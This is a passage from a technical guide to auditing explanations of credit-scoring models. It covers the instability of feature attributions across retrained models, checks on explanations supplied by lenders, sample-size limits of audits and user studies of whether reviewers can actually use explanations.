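The third step requires the edits as well as a comparison of the two scores, because a model could give both files the same total for different reasons, and only the edits would show this. Even when the change in the model is real, the auditor still has to decide whether the model is acceptable. The jump at 80% utilisation may be a deliberate credit policy or an accident of training, and the auditor has to ask the lender which it is.

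## Handling correlated features and retrained models

The stability tests so far kept the model fixed. When a lender retrains its model, the new one can give an applicant the same score for different reasons. This happens most easily with collinear features, which are so strongly correlated that a model can use either one with almost equal accuracy.

### Same score, different reasons

Suppose the lender adds two yes-or-no facts to its data, low income and a high debt-to-income ratio, and 99% of applicants have either both problems or neither. Model A adds 4 points to the original formula for low income and ignores the ratio, while Model B adds 4 points for a high ratio and ignores income. The models give identical scores to 99% of applicants, so their accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point. The denied applicant has both new problems and the original four, and scores 13.5 in each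 model.

| Baseline Shapley values | Low income | High debt ratio | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

A notice with two reasons would list low income and delinquency under model A, but a high debt ratio and delinquency under model B. Each notice describes its own model correctly.

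Chance can decide which kind of model the lender gets. In gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, each new decision tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that if the first tree happens to split on income, the errors it leaves make later trees slightly more likely to split on income too, and this advantage builds up. They compared one XGBoost model of about 15,000 trees with an average over independently trained models that had about as many trees in total. The average gave more stable importance rankings than the single large model. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 within groups of features, the mean rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.977 for the average and 0.938 for the single model.

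Lasso, a linear method, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. A random forest trains its trees independently, so chance differences in which correlated feature each tree uses largely average out.

### Why no ranking fits every model

The same three researchers prove a general limit in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026). They write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP value over many cases. They then ask for a ranking of the features that meets three requirements:

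- It is faithful to a model $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a collinear group, the first is more important in some model and the second is more important in another.

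Suppose a ranking met all three requirements for models A and B. Because it is complete, it puts either income or the debt ratio first. If it puts income first for model A, it must also do so for model B, because it is stable. But the debt ratio is more important in model B, so a faithful ranking must put the ratio first, which is a contradiction. Putting the ratio first leads to the same contradiction for model A.

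The argument needs only two models that order the features differently and the rule that two features cannot each rank above the other, so it does not depend on SHAP, the type of model or a particular level of correlation. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed that this core argument uses no other assumptions about models or data. The full formal project contains 305 theorems and 16 axioms, and checking it exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

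Results about the size of the effect need stronger assumptions, for example that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. One such result predicts that, at a correlation of 0.9, a boosted model splits on the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as on the others. The measured ratio was 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge when they compare it with Arrow's theorem on voting. Its practical importance therefore depends on how often retraining reverses the features' order of importance. If two features play exactly symmetrical roles in the data, swapping them in any model gives an equally accurate model with their importances swapped. A training method that treats both features alike will then produce models that rank each one higher half the time. Income and the debt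 ratio are not symmetrical, so only measurement can show how often their order changes.

### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models differed from the majority in which feature was more important. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

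A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. The team calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would miss about two-thirds of the pairs whose true rate is 10%. But the survey can also count too many datasets as unstable. By the team's figures, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the limit. A dataset with ten such pairs would have about a 54% chance of counting as unstable, if the pairs were independent. The survey is good evidence that reversals are common somewhere in the ranking, but it does not show how often they affect the top few reasons.

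Correlation causes reversals only when the two features are also about equally important. The team varied both conditions in simulations, and the table gives the flip rate, in per cent, for selected settings. This rate appears to be the share of model pairs that disagree, which can slightly exceed 50% when there are few models.

| Correlation | No difference in effect | Difference of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
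|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 53 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.9, second set of simulations | 51 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |

For a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, one row gives 48% and the other 0%. The team does not explain the conflict, so auditors should not take an exact threshold from either row. In both sets, the order is close to random when the effects are equal and stable when they differ by 1.0.

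Measurements on real data fit this pattern. In a dataset of breast tumours, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance did so in only 2%. Some of this variation came from the test cases, which changed with the seed. Keeping them fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs in the dataset from 37% to 23%.

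Independent evidence from credit data suggests that the top reason is often safer to rely on than those below it. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the accounts of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate. The same feature ranked first in 96 of them, but one mid-ranked feature appeared in 25 different positions.

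How much the most important features change after retraining also depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the top five features across 190 pairs of retrained models. The average Jaccard index was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree ensemble but 0.38 for a neural network, so two networks typically shared two or three of their top five features.

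The source of randomness also matters. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a boosted ensemble gave much the same explanation when only the seed changed, whereas a deep network's attributions could reverse sign. XGBoost can produce identical models for every seed if it uses all the rows and columns each time. Caraker and colleagues confirmed this, then trained such models on different samples of the data and found 45 unstable pairs. A lender could therefore pass a seed-only test by turning off random sampling.

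### Income and debt-to-income ratio

The main example in *The Attribution Impossibility* is a credit model in which income ranks as the most important feature after about half of the training runs and the debt-to-income ratio ranks first after the others. A declined applicant's notice would then cite insufficient income or excessive debt depending on the random seed.

The team's own simulation showed a much smaller effect. Income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, but their order flipped only 8% of the time. In data on 32,581 loans from the platform Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important.

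Another simulation split income into five correlated parts, including salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models. The result was more worrying, as 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants had a different top reason depending on which model the team used. This figure covers all 25 models, so it is not the chance that one retraining would change a particular notice. But it shows that a lender can make its reasons unstable by recording almost the same fact in several columns.

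### Testing a pair across retrained models

To test a pair, the auditor trains $M$ models with the lender's methods and records the difference in importance, $D_i = \varphi_j(f_i) - \varphi_k(f_i)$, for each. If $\bar{D}$ is the average difference and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation across models, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}.$$

Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. They suggest starting with five models and increasing to at least 25 if the order is unclear.

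Suppose income's importance exceeds the debt ratio's by 0.5 on average across models, with a standard deviation of 2. With 25 models, $Z$ is about $0.5/(2/5) = 1.25$, so the pair fails. With 100 models, $Z$ is about 2.5 and the pair passes, but the individual models are no more consistent. If the differences are normally distributed, the debt ratio still ranks above income in 40% of them.

If a pair of features passes the test, the auditor therefore knows which one is more important on average, but not whether a single model's ranking is reliable. The team says that a pair with $Z$ above 1.96 has a flip rate of at most about 2.5%, apart from a correction that shrinks as $M$ grows. However, the team's own formula for the share of models with the minority order is $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a pair that only just passes, that share is 19% with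 five models and 35% with 25. An auditor should report the observed share of models in each order as well as $Z$.

The number of models needed to establish the average order depends on the same two quantities. For a 95% chance that the averaged ranking has the right order, the team's formula is

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average difference. The income example needs 44 models. For the two measures of tumour size, the formula gives about 120. Averages of 25 models still changed the order of that pair 29.8% of the time. The rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but the team had trained only 50 models, which left no separate second set for comparison. The formula itself predicts about 14%.

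The paper's executive summary says that using at least 25 models reduces the flip rate below 1%. That holds for some simulated data. But in one comparison of three boosting programs, the worst pair in the tumour data still had a flip rate of 48% with 25 models, and one pair of monthly bills in the Taiwanese credit card data still had a rate of 16%. Twenty-five models is a reasonable start, but it doesn't guarantee a flip rate below 1%.

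### Averaging and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. In their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), the auditor averages each feature's attribution over independently trained models and reports a tie where the order remains unclear. They prove that, under their assumptions, no other unbiased way of combining the models gives a less variable result.

DASH, the full procedure in the paper on first-mover bias, trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values. Averaging over models retrained with the same settings but new seeds worked about as well on simulated linear data. On the tumour data, the mean rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.38 for the best single model, 0.86 for seed averaging and 0.93 for DASH. On California house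 prices, where the features were less correlated, DASH raised the mean rank correlation only from 0.969 to 0.978.

The advantage of seed averaging for an auditor is that it describes the lender's own training method. DASH restricts which features each tree can use so that different models rely on different members of a correlated group. It therefore describes a wider population of models, including some the lender would never have built.

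Neither average proves that the features deserve equal credit. The simulations treated an equal split within each group as correct, and Caraker and colleagues accept that when a model uses only one feature of a pair, an attribution showing this is legitimate. A tie may also occur only because the auditor trained too few models, so "order not established" is often the more accurate wording. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends reporting disagreement between the models alongside any averaged attribution, because the average can hide it.

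### Can an average explain one denial?

The applicant's decision came from one fixed model. If the auditor calculates exact Shapley values for that model with a fixed reference, retraining with a new seed cannot change them. Sampled versions of SHAP, however, can vary between runs on the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German credit records in which two runs on the same model and the same denied applicant had no top-three feature in common. Across the paper's experiments, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on small datasets, and less on large ones. An auditor should therefore remove the explainer's noise before attributing a change to retraining.

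The impossibility theorem concerns global rankings, but the same proof works for one applicant if two models order that applicant's features differently. Caraker and colleagues also argue that individual rankings are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones. Averaging over many people smooths out differences between models, so they regard the global test as a conservative screen for individual explanations.

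That argument assumes that averaging over people leaves the gap between two features unchanged, which may not be true. Suppose income always exceeds the debt ratio by 2 points for half of the applicants, and the ratio always exceeds income by 2 points for the other half. The two features are tied globally, so a tiny change in training can flip their global order, even though the order stays the same for every applicant. To find out whether one applicant's reasons would stay the same after retraining, the auditor has to explain that applicant's file with each retrained model.

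Even then, a lender cannot use an average over those models to give the reasons for the original denial. If the lender used model A, the average gives 2 points to a debt ratio that did not affect the score. Citing that ratio in the notice would break the rule that lenders must name factors they actually scored. The average also ranks delinquency and inquiries highest, so a notice with two reasons would omit the largest factors in model A and model B.

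Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting a tie, with a notice that describes income and the debt ratio as jointly the main risk factors. Grouped together, the two features get 4 points and rank first in both models, but the notice would be accurate only if the lender's model used both, which the auditor can check by rescoring. In model A, removing the low income lowers the score by 4 and removing the high debt ratio changes nothing, so the notice should name income.

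The average is exactly right in one case, when the lender bases its decisions on the average of several models' log-odds scores. The Shapley values of that combined score are the average of the models' Shapley values, provided they all use the same reference. Combining A and B would give 2 points for low income and 2 for a high debt ratio, and both would be real contributions to the score. The lender would have to run every model for each application, but it could then give reasons that are steadier and also true of the decision.

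The researchers give inconsistent advice on using DASH. Their paper on first-mover bias describes it as an offline check and advises lenders to record its ranking beside the production model's own. *The Attribution Impossibility* says that its theorem does not concern a single deployed model, but also tells organisations to require DASH or a similar average for attributions used in customer-facing decisions. The first recommendation is sound, but the second would replace an accurate account of one model with a summary of other models.

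### Are proxy audits coin flips?

Caraker and colleagues also apply their theorem to discrimination. An auditor may want to know whether a model relies on a proxy, such as a postcode that indicates race. If postcode and income are collinear and about equally important, each will rank above the other in about half of training runs. The team concludes that an audit based on one model's SHAP ranking is a coin flip, and that an audit of three such proxies would get all three right one time in eight. The second figure assumes the three results are independent.

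This is a fair warning about training procedures, but it does not make an audit of a deployed model random, because two auditors who rescore the same files with the same model will get the same answer. If each of them trains a new model, they may disagree about postcode and both be right about their own model. The 50% figure also applies only when the features are nearly equally important, and it concerns only which one ranks higher, so postcode can rank second and still cause people to be denied.

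More seriously, a lender could train 20 models and deploy the one in which postcode ranks lowest. That model might still deny almost the same people as the others, just as models A and B agree on 99% of applicants, so any difference in approval rates between racial groups could remain. A low rank for postcode is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment, even if the attribution is accurate. The auditor should also compare decisions across groups and ask how the lender chose the model.

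### Auditing the model and auditing the training procedure

| | The deployed model | The training procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which features produced this applicant's score? | Would the lender's methods give the same reasons again? |
| What the auditor varies | Entries in the applicant's file | The seed and, separately, the sample of training data |
| Main evidence | Exact attributions, confirmed by rescoring | The same file explained by every retrained model |
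| Role of averaging | None, unless the lender decides with the averaged score | A summary of what the procedure tends to learn, reported with the disagreement |
| What the result can support | The wording of a denial notice | A validator's decision to merge columns, change the method or accept the variation |

In the second audit, if all 25 retrained models put the same reason first, the validator can be 95% confident that another run would put a different reason first less than about 11% of the time. If the models disagree, the lender's original notice may still be correct, but the choice between two nearly interchangeable facts was partly luck. The validator can then ask the lender whether it needs both columns. Dropping one would remove that source of instability, but it would also change the model, so the lender would have to recheck the model's accuracy and decisions.

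## Verifying explanations supplied by the audited company

The tests described so far require the auditor to run the explainer, or at least to rescore altered files. In many audits, however, the company produces the explanations. The lender chooses the explainer, its settings and the reference, and the auditor receives applicants' files, each with a decision and a finished explanation. The auditor can't remove the delinquency from a file to see how far the score falls. Companies can also manipulate the explanations they supply, so the auditor has to treat each one as an unverified claim.

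### The company's room for choice

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation. A bank that has turned down a loan would rather give an explanation that the applicant can't contest. The bank has plenty of room to find one because it can reasonably choose among many explainers, settings, reference datasets and even models.

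On German credit records, the team found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even when both made the same prediction for a patient. The lender in the running example has similar freedom, since it can make delinquency the only reason for the denial or remove it from the list by choosing a different approved reference.

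Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable where interests conflict, even if the examiner is given more access. An examiner has to be able to query the model to check that the explanations relate to it at all. But an examiner who can do that can test directly for discrimination, so "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless". With the source code and training data, the examiner could also confirm that the company ran its explainer properly, but could not show that a different explainer or reference was the correct one.

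This argument is convincing when the auditor is examining the model, but weaker when the explanation itself is under audit, as with a US denial notice. An auditor who ignored the notices could not tell whether they were accurate. Some explanations also have a right answer. Once the lender says it uses Baseline Shapley on log-odds, with the problem-free applicant as the reference, the denied applicant's attribution is 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, and any other list is wrong. The lender can choose only the method and the reference.

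### Limiting that choice

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) also assume that the lender and the regulator want different things, but they let the regulator choose the explainer. The lender may use a complex model if the regulator is satisfied with a simple description of it, a linear regression on a few key variables. A generic explainer uses the variables that best summarise the score on average, while a targeted explainer uses those most closely related to the regulator's concern, such as unequal approval rates.

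The study tested this on credit bureau data, with a boosted-tree model built from more than 500 features. An unregulated lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The gap fell to 0.9 points with the generic explainer and almost to zero with the targeted one. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse. Explanations can therefore be useful despite a conflict of interest, at least when the regulator decides what they describe. The study assumes that the regulator receives an accurate description, so it does not help an auditor who doubts the description's accuracy.

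In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reply directly to Bordt and colleagues, using cryptography to address that doubt. The company first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to the model's weights but reveals nothing about them. It commits to LIME's settings in the same way, or publishes them. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that lets the applicant verify, without seeing the weights, that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model. LIME's random neighbours depend on one number from the company and one from the applicant, so neither side can choose them.

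For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, the company took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate a proof for standard LIME, and the applicant took about 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof establishes only that the company followed its stated procedure, not that the settings suit the question or that the explanation is faithful or stable.

### Checking pooled explanations against decisions

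Without such a proof, an auditor can still compare explanations with decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much an auditor, or applicants who pool their letters, can learn this way. It treats an explanation as a region $R_x$ around the applicant's file $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the decisions of the model $f$ inside that region. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who meets the stated conditions, and the rule gives them all the same decision. For LIME and gradients, the rule is a linear formula, but these methods only imply a region, so the company would have to state it.

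The consistency check measures how often the rule and the model disagree about people in the region:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr].$$

Suppose the lender, which declines anyone who scores 7 or more, tells the denied applicant that it declines people with a delinquency and recent inquiries. The auditor's pool contains 400 people with both, split evenly among the four combinations of history and utilisation. The lender declined only the 100 who also had a short history and high utilisation, so the stated rule is wrong for 75% of them. A rule based on delinquency, short history and high utilisation would make no errors.

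The auditor also needs a result for the explanations as a whole. A simple average could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones, so the auditor sets a limit $\gamma$, such as 10%, and estimates the share of applicants whose explanation reaches it:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_x\bigl[L(x) \ge \gamma\bigr].$$

To do this, the auditor can split the pool in two and check the explanations in one part against the decisions in the other.

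Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for trust. For example, if the people in the pool with high utilisation were exactly the people with many credit cards, a rule based on the number of cards instead of utilisation would pass, even though the lender's model ignores the number of cards.

The framework does not cover SHAP, because a list of Shapley values has no obvious region or rule. If the lender discloses scores as well as decisions, the auditor can check that the values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. But this check would not catch the false attribution of 5, 4.5, 0 and 0 from earlier, which also adds up to 9.5.

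### Why small regions need so many cases

The auditor can check a rule only against people who fall inside its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality, $\lambda$, as the share of the population in the explainer's smallest region. If a region contained only the applicant, any rule that repeated the decision would be perfectly accurate but would reveal nothing else. If it contained everyone, a simple rule would have to reproduce the whole model's decisions.

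Regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. If the features are independent and each region covers half of all applicants on every feature, each added feature halves the share of applicants in a region. Estimating one rule's error rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 185 people in its region.

| Features | Share of applicants in a region | Expected number among 10,000 | Pool needed for 185 in a region |
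|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 625 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 190,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 194 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.00001 | 199 billion |

An auditor might hope to combine rough estimates from many regions instead of measuring each one well. The lower bound limits what this can achieve. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the relative tolerance on the limit $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_2$ the tolerance on the estimated share, and write $\varepsilon$ for the larger of the two. For any auditing method, some model and explainer exist for which the estimate is inaccurate at least a third of the time if the number of pooled cases is

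$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The proof uses models for which a handful of cases per region provides no information at all, however many regions the auditor combines. Since $c_0$ is only 1/2,592 in the proof, the theorem shows how the requirement grows but does not give a practical sample size.

The upper bound shows that a large enough pool is sufficient. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the split-pool method needs at most about

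$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so halving the smallest region about doubles the number of cases.

The size of the regions in practice is less certain. The paper proves that they must be tiny for one artificial dataset of three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, where the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of a ball-shaped region is either wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, that maximum is about one case in 1.2 billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of photographs to be similarly local but did not measure this.

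Anchors may be easier to audit on credit data. An anchor that restricts only three features would cover one applicant in eight under the table's assumptions, even if the file had 30 features. The paper acknowledges that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features. The lower bound also requires at least one continuous feature, so it does not apply to the four yes-or-no facts in the credit model, where many applicants have identical files.

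Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) also support the negative result for anchors in *Learning Conditional Averages*. They prove that the sample size needed to learn the average decision in each applicant's region depends on how many applicants can be picked so that none is in another's region. This number is large when there are many small, separate regions. Knowing the model is not always enough, because the averages also depend on how common each kind of applicant is.

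### What truthful explanations can save

Explanations can make an audit less work if the auditor can trust them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) assumes that the auditor knows the type of model, can submit any file, and receives a truthful decision and explanation each time. The auditor wants to know whether changing one feature, such as sex, ever changes a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of files that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

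For a linear model, a single counterfactual is enough, provided it is the closest possible file with a different decision. For example, the second lender's score from earlier adds 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 points with no interaction, and the denied applicant has a 1 for each feature. If the features can take any value, the closest approved file has values just below 0.68 for delinquency, 0.73 for inquiries and 0.78 for each of the other two. The changes are proportional to the model's coefficients, and a feature that the model ignored would not change.

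This shortcut fails if the features can only be yes or no. The closest approval then comes from removing the delinquency, which lowers the score to 6.5. The other three features stay the same, even though the model uses them.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path of splits that led to the decision. If the audited feature is on the path, the auditor knows that the tree uses it. Otherwise, the auditor changes an input value to reach an unexplored branch and requests another explanation. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the size of the tree, but the averages were much lower for a credit default dataset with sex as the audited feature.

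| Depth of tree | Decision points and end points | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| 12 | 629 | 36 | 276 |
| 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The saving was smaller on a dataset of forest types, where random testing needed only 9 to 17 queries and paths reduced this to 2. For linear models, anchors are no more useful than the decisions alone in the worst case, but typical anchors more than halved the number of queries in an experiment on income data.

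These gains depend on the company being honest. If it answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect it. Yadav and colleagues suggest having the company give its model to a trusted third party that answers instead. If only the explanations might be false, checking them can take more work than they save. Verifying an anchor's stated accuracy to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 cases, compared with 300 pairs for random testing. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without anchors when the company is likely to lie, which agrees with Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the model directly.

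Auditors who don't trust a company can still use its help to verify overall statistics with fewer evaluations. In a protocol from *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the company evaluates a publicly selected sample of about $1/g^2$ cases, where $g$ sets the precision. Later auditors can verify the claimed statistics with about $1/g$ evaluations each. Ignoring constants, for $g = 0.01$ each auditor runs 100 evaluations instead of 10,000.

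### What each level of access allows

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. This is more than an auditor gets from letters alone. White-box access adds the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access can add code, data and documentation. Permission to inspect a model may not include permission to train it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the leading AI companies, lists fine-tuning separately from access to weights.

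A recent experiment suggests that querying a model freely can be enough to find serious faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on data from a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited every copy three times using only its predictions, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the purpose found all 24. The language model also described two networks without planted flaws, and seeing their weights barely improved its descriptions.

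However, the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The language model also reported many minor irregularities, and 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports failed a test against the average behaviour of the model it was examining. An auditor who uses such a tool should check each report by querying the examined model again.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor still can't establish |
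|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: pooled files, decisions and explanations | Whether rules with stated regions match the decisions, if enough people fall in each region | Whether SHAP values are correct; how the model treats files that nobody submitted |
| Free queries | The effect of changing any entry; Shapley values for a stated reference, if the model returns scores and has few enough features; differences in treatment between matched files | Whether the company uses the same model for real decisions; how often a rule holds among real applicants, without data on them |
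| Model and data | Whether the company ran its stated explainer and settings; how often its rules hold among real applicants; how much another reference would change the reasons | Which reasonable explainer or reference is the "correct" one; whether retraining would give the same reasons |
| Ability to retrain | Whether the company's training methods produce the same reasons again; whether equally accurate models would decide differently | Which of several equally good models the company should have chosen |

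An auditor who could query the small credit model freely, rather than only see its outputs, could settle the dispute over the attribution. The auditor could score all sixteen possible files, recalculate the attributions as 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, and reject 5, 4.5, 0 and 0. Those scores would also reveal the entire model, so a lender that wants to keep it secret has reason to demand a confidentiality agreement first.

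## Testing whether auditors can use the explanation

A validator may have the correct Shapley values for the denied applicant, know that they do not vary between runs, and have proof that the lender calculated them honestly. The validator can still read the values 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 and wrongly conclude that paying down the cards would lower the score by 2. Measuring how often this happens requires a test with people.

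### Measuring performance on a task

An explanation is usable if people do an audit task better with it than without it. The right measure depends on the task.

| Task | What the reviewer does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Decides whether a model relies on something it should not, and names it | Misses and false alarms |
| Predicting the model | Predicts the model's decisions on new files | Share of correct predictions |
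| Ranking models by bias | Puts several candidate models in order | Rank correlation with their measured bias |

In the prediction task, reviewers have to predict the model's output, even if they think that output is wrong. A loan officer who can tell which applicants will repay may be relying on experience and have learned nothing about the model.

A questionnaire is enough to measure satisfaction and trust, but these are poor substitutes for testing whether auditors can use an explanation. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend measuring both how well users think they understand a system and how well they actually do, because overconfident users may rely on it too much. Stumpf also notes that many studies of explanations involve no human participants.

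Technical training does not guarantee that people can use explanations correctly. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists over-trusted and misused interpretability tools, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

### A study with known answers

To test an explanation on fault-finding, an auditor needs models whose faults are known. Planted features provide them, and the study can then run as follows:

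1. Prepare equal numbers of faulty and clean models.
2. Assign reviewers at random to three groups, and give everyone the same files and decisions. The first group gets no explanation, the second gets the real attributions, and the third gets random numbers that look like attributions.
3. Ask each reviewer whether each model has a fault, which feature is responsible, and how confident they are. Count a fault as found only if the reviewer names the right feature.
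4. Tell half of each group what kind of fault to suspect, because a warning changed people's verdicts in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues.
5. Count misses and false alarms separately.

The test includes a group with random numbers because extra material can change people's behaviour even if it contains no information. It may make them work harder or reassure them. Each person should be in only one group, since anyone who has already judged the models without an explanation has had practice.

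Overall accuracy can hide what an explanation does. Suppose reviewers judge 20 faulty and 20 clean models.

| | Faulty models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 26 of 40 |
| With attributions | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 26 of 40 |

Both groups are right 65% of the time, but the attributions cut the misses from 12 to 6 and raised the false alarms from 2 to 8. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say "yes" with the measure

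$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of faulty models that reviewers flag, $F$ is the share of clean models that they flag, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Here $d'$ falls from 1.03 to 0.78. The attributions made reviewers more suspicious but slightly worse at telling faulty models from clean ones.

That could still be worthwhile. If one deployed model in 20 is faulty, then among 1,000 models, reviewers with the attributions would find 15 more faults but raise 285 more false alarms. A bank that can check each flag by rescoring a few files may accept this, but one that has to suspend every flagged model probably would not.

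### Winning support for a discriminatory model

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested the effect of adding accurate but unhelpful material. Their model used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

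Each of the 83 participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and short profiles of similar candidates. These short profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

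| | Most material | The other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 |

Trust rose as well, from 16.8 with the least material to 25.3 with the most. The version with the most material would therefore have done best in a satisfaction survey, although it led people to follow more of the model's errors. In the group with the least material, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group correctly worked out how the model made its decisions.

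The accuracy figure is true but can make the model seem better than it is. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

The study had no fair model for comparison, so it could not measure false alarms. Some of the 12 people who suspected bias might have suspected it in a fair model too, and the extra material may have made people less willing to call any model biased. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the use of race and gender. The results therefore concern the material around an attribution more than the attribution itself. An auditor should test the whole page that reviewers will see, including any accuracy figures and charts.

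### Predicting an image model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment on the prediction task, with 1,150 online participants. For each of three sets of photographs, they analysed responses from about 240 people in eight groups. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Six groups saw heatmaps from different explainers while studying. The seventh saw a map of visually striking areas, unrelated to the model, and the eighth saw no map.

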